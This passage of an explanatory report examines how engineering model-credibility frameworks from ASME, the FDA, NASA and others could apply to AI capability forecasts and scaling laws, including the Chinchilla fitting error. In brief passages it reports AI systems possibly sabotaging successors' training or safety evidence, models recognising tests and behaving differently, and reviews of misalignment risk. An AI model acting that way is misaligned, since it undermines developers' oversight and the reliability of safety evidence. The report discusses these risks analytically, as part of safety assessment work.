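| 8. Calculation verification and uncertainty in the context of use | Numerical error and uncertainty in the simulations that the decision rests on |

The category numbers are labels and do not rank the evidence. The FDA recommends that every submission address code verification, numerical error, and whether the model can reproduce the real world. Submissions usually address the last of these through validation, but calibration, emergent behaviour and plausibility can also contribute. Pathmanathan said that good calibration results can sometimes support a model, often as a complement to validation. A scaling law's fit to the small training runs would belong in category 2, calibration.

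### The scope objection

A scaling law falls outside the scope of both documents. ASME limits V&V 40 to physics-based models of medical devices. It adds that the subcommittee considers the standard general enough for other disciplines, but those disciplines can also use physics-based models, as bridge engineering does. The remark therefore does not show that the standard covers scaling laws, which are curves fitted to data.

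The FDA's guidance covers models built on known laws, such as Newton's, and explicitly excludes standalone statistical and data-driven models. Pathmanathan describes these as two ends of a spectrum, with many models in between, and concedes that there is no clear dividing line. For hybrids, the FDA recommends separating the parts as far as possible and applying the guidance only to the physics-based parts. A scaling law gets all its constants from training runs, so it belongs near the data-driven end. NASA's standard does cover regression models.

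The exclusion is unlikely to disappear soon. ASME's *Digital Engineering* page lists a revision of V&V 40 in progress, but IEC's planned international standard, *Medical devices — In silico technologies — Part 2* (2026), registered in May 2026, also leaves out data-driven and statistical models.

Nobody can say that a capability forecast complies with V&V 40, or that ASME or the FDA has approved this use of the framework. But neither body has concluded that fitted models are untrustworthy, and the FDA refers their makers to other advice. Whether the framework would work for a scaling law depends on why its writers designed it for physics-based models.

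### Why physics makes validation easier

Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, set out the assumptions behind the ASME approach. They divide the gap between a measured value O and a predicted value P into three errors:

O − P = α + ε + ν

- α comes from scatter and measurement error in the data that went into the model.
- ε comes from gaps in the scientific knowledge behind the model.
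- ν comes from solving the equations only approximately.

If α averages to zero over many validation tests, the average gap is ε + ν. If verification has also shown that ν is much smaller than ε, almost all of the average gap is ε, so the tests measure how wrong the science in the model is.

To use the model away from the tested points, engineers also assume that ε stays small over a wide range of inputs and then grows smoothly. For a steel bridge, they understand the material well enough to know roughly at what load the beam equation will start to fail.

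Viceconti and colleagues argue that statistical and machine-learning models do not generally meet these assumptions. In their view, such models use no prior knowledge that could be incomplete and have no equations to solve approximately, so ε and ν disappear, but the remaining error may not average out to zero. They conclude that these models are "never truly validated", because the only support for such a model is that it has worked so far.

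This description does not quite fit a scaling law, which assumes a form for the equation that could be wrong. In an example with invented constants, two developers have the same small training runs, the largest of which used 64 times as much compute as the smallest. One fits a curve with a floor, 1.7 + 0.7/C^(1/6), where C is compute relative to the smallest run. The other fits a curve without a floor, 2.40/C^0.0379.

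| Compute relative to the smallest run | Loss with a floor | Loss without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 2.22 |
| 64 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 19,200 | 1.84 | 1.65 |

The curves never differ by more than about 0.02 over the small runs, a gap that ordinary variation between runs could hide. At 300 times the compute of the largest small run, they are 0.18 apart, and the curve without a floor predicts almost twice the improvement. The difference is an error in the assumed equation, or ε in the notation above. The developers have no law of physics from which to work out which curve to use or where either one will stop working.

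A scaling law is perhaps closer to what Viceconti and colleagues call grey-box models, which combine some understanding of the system with a fitted part. They think the ASME approach can still be useful for these models, but that any claim about how the error changes with the inputs is hard to defend. As a "first educated guess", they recommend validating the model at many points within a range of inputs and never trusting a prediction outside that range.

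Taken literally, that rule would forbid any forecast for a training run larger than those already checked. The rule is probably too strict for loss, because Marin's Delphi forecast succeeded. But that result extended the validated range only to 10²³ operations, and only for that recipe. A developer who wants to forecast a run 20 times larger has a good precedent, but still needs to argue why the curve should hold.

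### What carries over to a scaling law

Most of the ASME factors can be applied to a scaling law, though some need changes.

| Group of factors | Fit with a scaling law |
|---|---|
| Code verification | Good. A developer can invent data with known constants and check that the fitting program recovers them. |
| Calculation verification | Partial. There is no grid of small steps, so discretization error does not arise. But the fitting program can stop before it finds the best constants, and people can enter the wrong numbers. |
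| Model form and inputs | Good, and more important than usual, because physics does not determine the equation. |
| Comparator | Good. Developers can have too few large runs, or too narrow a range of them, just as engineers can have too few implants. |
| Assessment | Good. Comparing a forecast with a result works in the same way. |
| Applicability | Difficult. The question is the same, but developers have less knowledge with which to answer it. |

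*A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model* sets a precedent for changing the list. It applies the ASME framework to a simulation of how people respond to different doses of a tuberculosis treatment. Its plan for calculation verification includes checks that a solution exists and is unique, and that the sample of simulations is large enough.

The exclusion is therefore a good reason not to claim compliance and to be especially careful about applicability, but a much weaker reason to ignore model risk. A wrong decision does the same harm whether the forecast came from a physics-based model or a fitted curve.

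### Frameworks for models fitted to data

ASME has a separate subcommittee, VVUQ 70, for artificial intelligence and machine learning, but it has not yet produced a standard. ASME's web page lists one as upcoming, and its March 2026 portfolio of published documents contains nothing from the subcommittee.

Its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a possible approach in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. Kaizer notes that engineers have used data-driven models for over a century, and asks why they should be treated differently from physics-based ones. Kaizer treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven models, where people know something beyond the current data. The framework starts from axioms that must be true of any credible model, and an assessor checks whether each can reasonably be shown to hold.

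If Kaizer is right, the scope objection is much weaker. A scaling law would belong to the general case, and its developers would need more data to make up for having less outside knowledge. But the proposal does not settle the matter, because Kaizer designed it for models that predict physical values, and losses and benchmark scores are not physical values.

Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, has adapted an older scheme. Its Predictive Capability Maturity Model of 2007 grades simulations from 0 to 3 on six elements. As in the ASME standard, the level a team needs depends on the consequences of the decision and on how much the decision rests on the simulation. Acquesta (2024), in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, proposes a version for machine learning:

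| Original element | Version for machine learning |
|---|---|
| Geometric fidelity | Data representation, because a machine-learning model can be no more credible than its training data |
| Physics models | Consistency with knowledge of the field, which need not be physics |
| Code verification and solution verification | A combined evaluation of code and solution |
| Validation | Validation |
| Uncertainty quantification | Uncertainty quantification |
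| (none) | Explainability |

Acquesta thinks validation and uncertainty quantification transfer easily to machine-learning models, but that the combined evaluation of code and solution is one of the hardest elements to define. This is partly because these models do not start from equations. Scaling laws do, and a curve with five constants is also much easier to inspect than a neural network, so in this respect scaling laws are a simpler case than the ones Sandia had in mind.

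Sandia's scheme would judge a neural network that predicts, say, an epidemic, so a forecaster would have to apply the scheme to the fitted curve instead. The same is true of *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025), which adapts existing engineering standards into 16 recommendations. One that is still directly useful to a forecaster is to specify separately the domains where the team verified, calibrated and validated the model, and the domain where people will use it.

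Chemical regulators offer a closer precedent. They use fitted models called (Q)SARs, short for (quantitative) structure-activity relationships, to predict properties such as toxicity from the structure of a molecule. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for judging them. A model should have:

- a defined endpoint, meaning a clear statement of what it predicts
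- an unambiguous algorithm
- a defined domain of applicability
- appropriate measures of how well it fits, how robust it is and how well it predicts
- a mechanistic interpretation, if possible

A scaling law could easily meet the first two principles, with the loss on a named set of texts as the endpoint and a published equation and fitting procedure as the algorithm. The last principle is more lenient than NASA's requirement for conceptual validation, so a curve that works for reasons nobody understands could still be acceptable. The domain of applicability is harder to satisfy. For a (Q)SAR, it normally covers chemicals similar to those used to build the model, and regulators have less reason to trust a prediction for a chemical outside it. A forecast for an AI model much larger than any yet trained lies outside the corresponding domain.

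The FDA has also extended the risk-based approach to AI. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance with a seven-step credibility assessment for AI models that produce evidence for decisions about drugs. The FDA's device guidance excludes data-driven models of this kind, but the assessment begins the same way, with the question of interest, the context of use and the model risk.

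## What a wrong forecast would cost in three uses

A developer can use one scaling law to choose the size of a training run and then use it again to argue that the resulting AI model will be harmless. The curve and its evidence are the same both times, but a mistake wastes money in the first case and could cost lives in the second. Most decisions that rest on capability forecasts fall under one of three uses:

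- Planning use: choosing the size and budget of a training run.
- Test-scheduling use: deciding when to test an AI model again for dangerous abilities.
- Inability use: concluding, without tests, that a coming AI model cannot do a dangerous task.

The table states the question of interest and the context of use for each, with biological weapons as the dangerous ability.

| Use | Question of interest | Context of use |
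|---|---|---|
| Planning | Which number of parameters and training tokens will give the lowest loss by the deadline on the chips available? | A scaling law fitted to smaller runs of the same recipe predicts the final loss of each candidate. The team also considers measurements of how fast the chips run. |
| Test-scheduling | Could the developer's newest AI model give serious help with biological weapons before the next planned tests? | A trend in test scores predicts the earliest date at which this could happen. The developer tests before that date, and the tests decide whether the ability is there. |
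| Inability | Will the next AI model be able to give serious help with biological weapons? | A forecast puts the next AI model below the danger level. The developer releases it without testing for this ability and without special safeguards. |

### Forecasts that are too high or too low

A forecast is too high if it overstates what the AI model will be able to do. For loss, that means predicting a number below the real one.

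In planning, a forecast that is too high leads the developer to pay for a large run with disappointing results. A forecast that is too low leads to a smaller run than the budget justified, or to weeks of unnecessary preparation. Either error mainly harms the developer, who usually notices it early by measuring the loss throughout training.

The consequences of the two errors differ much more when the forecast is used to schedule tests. If the forecast is too high, the developer tests early and wastes some staff time. If it is too low, the AI model has the ability before anyone tests for it. Suppose a developer treats a score of 60 on a biology test as its alarm level. Its newest AI model scores 40, and the forecast is that scores will rise by 4 points a month, so the developer expects them to reach 60 in five months and schedules the next test for the end of month four. If scores actually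 rise by 8 points a month, they pass 60 after two and a half months, and people use the AI model for six weeks without knowing what it can do.

A fixed rule to test at least every three months would cut those six weeks to two. If the developer uses the forecast only to test earlier than the rule requires, a forecast that is too low leaves the developer no worse off than the rule alone would.

The gap matters even if the developer tests every AI model before release. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sabotage by AI systems is most likely to become possible first inside AI companies. An AI system there could interfere with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

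When a developer uses a forecast to argue that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability, a forecast that is too high leads to unnecessary safeguards, which may delay a release and block legitimate questions from biologists. If the forecast is too low, the developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards. No later test is planned that would reveal the mistake, so the first sign of it could be an attack. If the developer has published the model's parameters, it can't recall them.

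### NASA's criticality matrix

NASA combines the influence of a model with the consequence of a wrong decision in a matrix of five levels by five.

| Influence | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 4: Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3: Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
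| 2: Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1: Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Models in the red boxes are clear candidates for the whole standard. For models in the yellow boxes, the project's managers and NASA's technical authority decide together whether to apply it. Teams have little obligation to apply it to models in the green boxes. The matrix is guidance, and projects may adjust it.

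"Catastrophic" here covers death or permanent disability, but also a missed launch window and a cost overrun that gets a programme cancelled. As an example of how a project might set its own cost boundaries, NASA suggests classing an overrun as moderate above 5 percent of the programme's budget, significant above 10 percent and catastrophic above 15 percent.

The column for planning use therefore depends on who is planning. A bad forecast that wastes $150 million uses up 7.5 percent of a $2 billion programme's budget, which is moderate. The same loss is almost 19 percent of an $800 million budget, which is catastrophic. Open Athena's run is probably closer to the second case because the team could not easily repeat it, though nobody's life depends on it.

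Test-scheduling for biological weapons belongs in the catastrophic column, as does the inability use. NASA's table grades only the severity of an outcome, not its likelihood, so this rating holds even if a late test would probably harm nobody. The FDA also considers likelihood, so an assessor who followed its approach could give test-scheduling a lower consequence rating, particularly if the developer always tests again before release.

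NASA's scale also has no level above death, so an accident that kills one technician and an epidemic that kills a million people get the same grade. A project team would have to add a level to distinguish them.

### Why an untrained AI model sets a minimum

The row in the matrix depends on what other evidence the decision maker has, and NASA's influence table lists the combinations that correspond to each level. For a capability forecast, the "real system" is the finished AI model, "similar systems" are earlier AI models, and "another credible model" is a second forecast model with separate grounds for trusting it.

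| Influence | Data on the real system in its real environment | Data on similar systems | Another credible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | None | None | No |
| 4: Significant | None | Ample | No |
| 4: Significant | None | None | Yes |
| 3: Moderate | None | Ample | Yes |
| 3: Moderate | Limited | Ample | No |
| 2: Minor | Limited | Some | Yes |
| 2: Minor | Some | Does not matter | No |
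| 1: Negligible | Some | Some | Yes |
| 1: Negligible | Ample | Does not matter | No |

Before training starts, there is no real system to measure, so only the rows with "None" in the second column apply. The lowest of these is level 3, and reaching it takes both ample data on earlier AI models and a second credible forecast. In the catastrophic column, every box from level 3 upward is red, so any decision with catastrophic consequences is red if it uses a forecast about an untrained AI model, however good the forecast is.

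| Use, before training starts | Influence | Consequence | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 3 or 4 | From minor to catastrophic, depending on the budget | Yellow or red |
| Test-scheduling | 3 or 4 | Catastrophic | Red |
| Inability | 3 to 5 | Catastrophic | Red |

The range for planning and test scheduling assumes that the developer has many measurements from earlier AI models. Using a forecast to argue that a model lacks an ability reaches level 5 if nobody has tested earlier AI models for that ability and no other forecast exists.

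NASA's written description of level 2 is looser than the table, which leaves a way around this result. It allows a decision to rest on data from the real system, data from a similar system *or* another credible model, with the model in question giving limited support. A developer could say that it relies mainly on tests of its last AI model and gives the forecast little weight, which would make the forecast level 2, and yellow.

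Relying on tests of the last AI model is not a very convincing way to avoid forecasting. Those tests are relevant to the next model only if the two will have similar abilities, and assuming so is itself a capability forecast, though one without an equation. The table is the better guide here because it separately requires data on the real system.

### Checkpoints and tests of the finished AI model

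Once training is under way, developers can test checkpoints, which are copies of the AI model saved partway through training, just as they would test any other AI model. If a checkpoint counts as "limited" data on the real system, then some results from earlier AI models and a second credible forecast bring the influence down to level 2, which moves a catastrophic decision from red to yellow.

For loss, there is a good case for counting it. A checkpoint comes from the actual run, with the same network and the same training text, and there may be little left to predict. Take the invented equation from the first section, with 8 billion parameters and 216 billion tokens. Halfway through the tokens it gives a loss of 2.09, and at the end 2.05. (Real runs often change the training settings near the end, which the equation leaves out.)

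The case is much weaker for a dangerous ability. A small change in loss can accompany a large change on one task. A checkpoint also has not had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use software tools, so it is probably better classed as a similar system. A developer could strengthen the case by giving a late checkpoint a short version of the remaining training and testing it with the tools that users will have.

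Checkpoints also come too late for some decisions. The developer chooses the size of the run and commits the chips before the first checkpoint exists.

Testing the finished AI model lowers the forecast's influence much further. In NASA's table, influence falls to level 2 with some test data on the real system and to level 1 with ample data, because the decision maker can rely mostly on the test results. Even then, a decision with potentially catastrophic consequences stays yellow.

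This only works if the tests can still detect the ability. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated: AI models now score near the top. A saturated test can't show how far a model's ability exceeds it. Under NASA's table, data should also come from the real environment. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

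### What companies and regulators ask for

Safety policies have used forecasts mainly to schedule tests, often without calling them forecasts. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, planned new evaluations for every doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, aimed for a new round at every sixfold increase. Both companies have since revised these documents. Each rule relies on a forecast that no dangerous ability will go from safely absent to present within one interval. Under the sixfold rule, that forecast has to hold over a much larger increase in compute.

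The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy explicitly called for staff to make informal forecasts of whether further training would change the test results before the next full round of tests. Anthropic had good reason to look ahead because it had promised in its original policy to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.

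The version in force since July 2026 has no general requirement to forecast capabilities. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that includes "capability and alignment evaluations" and their results for each AI model that exists on a date no more than 30 days before publication. The report must also have a forward-looking part describing plans for monitoring risks, but Anthropic does not have to predict what its next AI model will be able to do.

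Anthropic does use forecasts at two narrower points. If it justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other companies' AI models already pose, it must discuss how its "current and future model capabilities" compare with its competitors'. And one way to cross its threshold for automated research is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example of doubling, training compute and the efficiency of methods each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined gain of ninefold. At double the rate, a year brings two years' progress, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

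The word "expect" makes this a forecast. Crossing the threshold calls for much stronger protections, and it makes outside review mandatory if Anthropic also removes important information from the public report. If the forecast is too low, these measures will come late.

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Under the code's safety and security chapter, companies that sign must estimate when they expect to have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. This is closest to the test-scheduling use, since a company and its regulator can use the estimate to judge how long they have to prepare.

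None of these policy provisions allows the pure form of the inability use, in which a company skips its tests because a forecast looks reassuring, though a weaker form is easier to find.

### When low risk rests on limited ability

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, was low. The first of the argument's eight claims is that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Most of the others concern how well the models are aligned and whether safeguards would stop them.

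Three researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that it is right, but mainly because the AI models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, though the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

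Anthropic's policy allows this kind of argument. While the risk is "merely plausible", the case for safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations". That is reasonable for existing AI models, because people can test them, but developers are working to remove those limitations in future models.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a catastrophe requires an AI model that can cause one, is misaligned and gets past the safeguards. Each probability takes the earlier conditions into account to keep the arithmetic simple.

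| AI model | Capable | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Successor | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Successor, with strong evidence of alignment | 50% | 0.2% | 50% | 0.05% |

In the middle row, the risk grows fiftyfold only because the AI model became more capable. Calling that successor low-risk before training it requires a forecast that it won't be so capable, and the decision then depends mostly on that forecast. In NASA's terms, the forecast's influence is level 4, or level 3 if a second credible forecast agrees, and the decision is red either way. With the evidence in the bottom row, the conclusion would hold even if the forecast were wrong. Better alignment evidence can therefore lower the influence of a capability forecast in practice, even though it would not change the level in NASA's table, where only information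 about the same question counts.

In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low, and extended this judgement to future models within a specified scope (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Limiting the scope is sensible because it gives the forecast a boundary, but someone still has to decide whether a new model falls inside it. If they decide by testing the model, the forecast matters little. If they decide from its size or training compute, this is another case of the inability use. Anthropic's 2026 report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

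A forecast of when the next AI model will cross a threshold is hard to use if people cannot agree whether the last one did. In November 2026 METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, this time with extensive access to Anthropic's private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July AI models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

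## Evidence from theory, refitting and outside review

An assessor can examine much of the evidence for a capability forecast before anyone trains the AI model it concerns. The equation should have a sound rationale and a correct fit to good data, and people outside the team should have checked the work. Under NASA's rules the rationale comes first, because a forecast model without conceptual validation cannot score above level 0 for validation.

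Researchers call the standard equation, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, the Chinchilla law, after an AI model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) explain in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law research, that the equation's three terms come from an argument about separate sources of error. That argument does not explain why the last two terms are power laws, in which each doubling of N or D removes the same fraction of the term.

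### Why loss might follow a power law

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two cases. In the "variance-limited" case, the developer keeps the AI model's size fixed and adds more data. A finite training set is a random sample, so what the AI model learns from it is slightly off, and the variance of that error falls in proportion to 1/D, where D is the size of the training set. The loss therefore approaches a limit, and the gap between the loss and that limit halves whenever the data double.

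That would be an exponent of 1, and the exponents in fitted laws for language are usually far lower. Bahri and colleagues explain lower exponents with a "resolution-limited" case, where one resource is plentiful and the other is the bottleneck. When data are the bottleneck, the argument has four steps:

1. Each training example is a point in a space of d dimensions, where d is the number of independent ways in which examples differ.
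2. For a new example, the AI model relies on nearby training points. The typical distance to the nearest one shrinks as D^(−1/d). Halving it takes twice as many points along a line, four times as many on a flat surface, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions.
3. If the right answer changes smoothly from point to point, the loss shrinks with a fixed power of that distance, typically the fourth.
4. The loss therefore falls as D^(−4/d).

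With 12 dimensions, the exponent is one third, so eight times as much data halves the loss. A similar argument applies to parameters, which the AI model uses to divide the space into smaller regions. The two cases can occur together. In the simple linear models of *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), the exponent for the scarce resource depends on the data, while the exponent for the plentiful one is 1.

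Bahri and colleagues found exponents close to 4/d on artificial tasks with a known number of dimensions, d. They describe the relationship as "less clear" on standard datasets, where they had to estimate d. Smoothness is also a doubtful assumption for text, because adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse what should come next.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead assume that predicting text requires many separate skills and facts, each of which an AI model has either learned or not. The model learns them in order of how often they are used, and the k-th skill is used with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1). A model that has learned the first n skills still predicts badly wherever it needs a later one. Adding up the frequencies of all the later skills gives a remaining loss proportional to 1/n^α. If every skill takes up the same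 number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the loss above the floor falls as 1/N^α.

The exponent for data is smaller than the exponent for parameters, because rare skills seldom appear in the training text. If a skill must appear a fixed number of times in the data before an AI model learns it, the exponent for data is α/(α+1). With α = 1/3, halving the remaining loss takes eight times as many parameters or 16 times as much data.

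In an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, Michaud and colleagues found, as they expected, that networks learned each subtask abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly. Their evidence from real language models was weaker. Six models in the public Pythia suite followed a power law, but the seventh and largest did not, and the researchers left it out of the fit. The loss on most individual tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of in one jump. The researchers suggest that most tokens depend on several skills, which may be true but makes the theory harder to refute.

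Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted an exponent without fitting any constant to the scaling curve. They needed two properties of the text:

- The statistical link between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, as n^(−β).
- The next token becomes easier to predict as more of the preceding text is available. The uncertainty above its floor falls as n^(−γ).

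A training set of D tokens has sampling noise of about 1/√D, which hides any weaker correlation between tokens. The model can therefore use context only up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)), and its loss above the floor falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

The prediction closely matched the measured curves for small AI models of two designs, trained on short stories and on Wikipedia articles. This is probably the best evidence that a scaling law has an explanation. But the prediction covers only scaling with data, not with parameters, and both datasets are small. Cagnetta and colleagues also estimated γ from the losses of trained AI models, because counting every long passage directly is impractical, so the prediction is not fully independent of the behaviour it predicts.

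The explanations differ on where the curve might bend, which a forecaster would want to know. If Bahri and colleagues are right, a new mix of text could change the exponent. In the skills theory, the curve would bend if rare skills did not follow the same frequency pattern as common ones. In the derivation by Cagnetta and colleagues, the law stops holding once the useful context is longer than the AI model can process at once. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three distinct explanations of resolution-limited scaling, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) still treats the cause of the power law as an open question.

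### Whether this is conceptual validation

NASA requires a concept that is correct and adequate to the problem, even if scientists disagree about the underlying mechanism. There is a reasonable case that loss forecasts meet this requirement, because the three terms make sense, several separate arguments lead to a power law, and one of those arguments has predicted an exponent at small scale.

The equation is wrong under some conditions. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that its predicted loss rises without limit as the amount of training data shrinks. With the invented constants from the first section, the equation predicts a loss of 11.1 for an AI model with 1 billion parameters and only 1 million tokens of training text, which is worse than the 10.4 of a model that has learned nothing and gives equal probability to each of 32,000 possible tokens. The equation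 also cannot represent overfitting, where an AI model memorises a small training set and gets worse on new text, and it treats repeated tokens the same as new ones.

These faults hardly matter for a run that reads plentiful text once, so a team could narrowly pass conceptual validation by limiting its forecast to such runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a fitted power law "does not identify the mechanism by itself", so a strict assessor who wanted to know how far the curve will hold could reasonably refuse to pass the forecast.

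Nothing comparable exists for benchmark scores. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) forecast scores with an S-shaped curve that has a flat floor, which they chose because it matched their measured scores. The limits of 0 and 100 percent are a reason for the curve to flatten at both ends, but not for it to rise at any particular point. The skills theory offers a reason why one task might improve suddenly. To predict when, a forecaster would need to know how often the training text calls for the relevant skill, and nobody appears to have such figures for dangerous tasks.

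On this evidence, benchmark forecasts fail conceptual validation, which keeps them at NASA's level 0 for validation. The ASME standard is more lenient because it grades the form of the equation separately from the comparison with measurements, so a weakness in one does not cancel good results in the other.

### The mistake in the Chinchilla fit

A sound equation still gives bad forecasts if its constants are wrong. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used three methods to work out how to divide compute between parameters and data. In the third, they fitted all five constants to results from their more than 400 training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce that fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered data for 245 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure, which gave each loss to within about 0.01. They set aside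 five runs with very few tokens per parameter and fitted the same equation to the other 240.

| | DeepMind's fit | Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Recommended tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

A fitting program adjusts the constants to reduce the total error, and stops when further steps make little difference. DeepMind's program averaged the error over the runs instead of adding it up, so every improvement looked hundreds of times smaller and the program stopped before finding the best constants. One of DeepMind's lead authors later confirmed this. Under the ASME standard, stopping early would count as numerical solver error.

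The same fault affected DeepMind's estimate of uncertainty, which came from refitting the equation many times to random selections of the data. Each time, the program stopped close to where it had started, so DeepMind reported that the exponent for the best model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated an interval about 50 times wider, and estimated that an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would have required about 600,000 training runs.

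DeepMind's paper also rounds b, the exponent on the token count, to 0.28, while a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data term about 13 percent too large, which adds 0.04 to the predicted loss. This rounding caused most of the mismatch between the printed equation and the data.

The early stop made the fit overstate the benefit of larger training runs. Suppose a developer uses 100 times the compute of the Chinchilla AI model to train a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as many tokens. The predicted fall in loss is 0.115 with DeepMind's unrounded constants and 0.088 with the refitted ones, so the original fit overstates the gain by about 30 percent.

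Following the wrong advice on tokens per parameter would have done surprisingly little harm. DeepMind actually used 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla, in line with its other two methods. According to the refitted equation, using 70 with the same compute would have raised the loss by only 0.004, equivalent to wasting about 15 percent of the compute. Loss changes slowly near the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, so planners can tolerate a fairly poor fit.

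Leaving out the five unusual runs also changed the answer, though less than the early stop did. With those runs included, the recommendation becomes 25.6 tokens per parameter, and B becomes 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, so the data hardly determine B. Besiroglu and colleagues published both versions, so readers can judge the exclusion for themselves.

The faulty fit also made the skills theory look more accurate than it was. From DeepMind's exponent for parameters, the theory predicts a data exponent of about 0.25, not far from the 0.285 DeepMind reported. From the refitted parameter exponent, it predicts 0.26, but the refitted data exponent is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes an error in the same direction, with the theory usually underestimating how quickly loss falls with more training steps.

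### Why two scaling laws disagreed

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had published a different scaling law. In it, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, compared with C^0.50 in the Chinchilla law. Under Kaplan's law, a developer with a hundred times as much compute should use 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many tokens, while under the Chinchilla law the developer should use ten times as many of each. A developer who followed the earlier law would have built AI models too large for their training data.

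Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of the gap to how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan's team studied small AI models and left out the embeddings, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The embeddings' share of the parameters falls from more than a third in the smallest AI model DeepMind used to about 1 percent in the largest. Leaving them out therefore reduces the parameter counts of small AI models by a much larger fraction, which tilts the fitted curve. When Pearce and Song simulated DeepMind's study with Kaplan's way of counting and at Kaplan's scale, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

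Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's law by training models on two collections of text. They found three causes of its disagreement with the Chinchilla law: the computation in the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up period at the start of training, and training settings that should have changed with model size. After they corrected all three, their results agreed closely with the Chinchilla law.

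These causes all lie in the training runs or the definition of N, not in the fitting program. They are faults of data pedigree, which verification would not have caught. If Kaplan's team had tested its program on invented data, the program could have recovered the right constants and the law would still have been wrong.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found a problem with DeepMind's parameter counts. They recalculated the counts from the published designs of 50 AI models, and the standard formula gave a different count from DeepMind's in every case, by 7.4 percent on average and 15.2 percent at worst. The recommendation stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter with either set of counts. If every count is wrong by the same percentage, the constant A in the fit changes and the exponents hardly move, but if every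 count misses the same *number* of parameters, the percentage error is larger for small AI models and the exponent changes. This is why errors of up to 15 percent had little effect on DeepMind's result, while leaving out the embedding parameters had a large effect on Kaplan's.

### A popular method that fails on perfect data

Many developers use Approach 2, a simpler technique from DeepMind's paper. At each of several compute budgets, they train AI models of different sizes, fit a parabola to the losses, and take the size at its lowest point as the best for that budget. They then fit a straight line to the best sizes on logarithmic scales and extend it to the budget of the large run.

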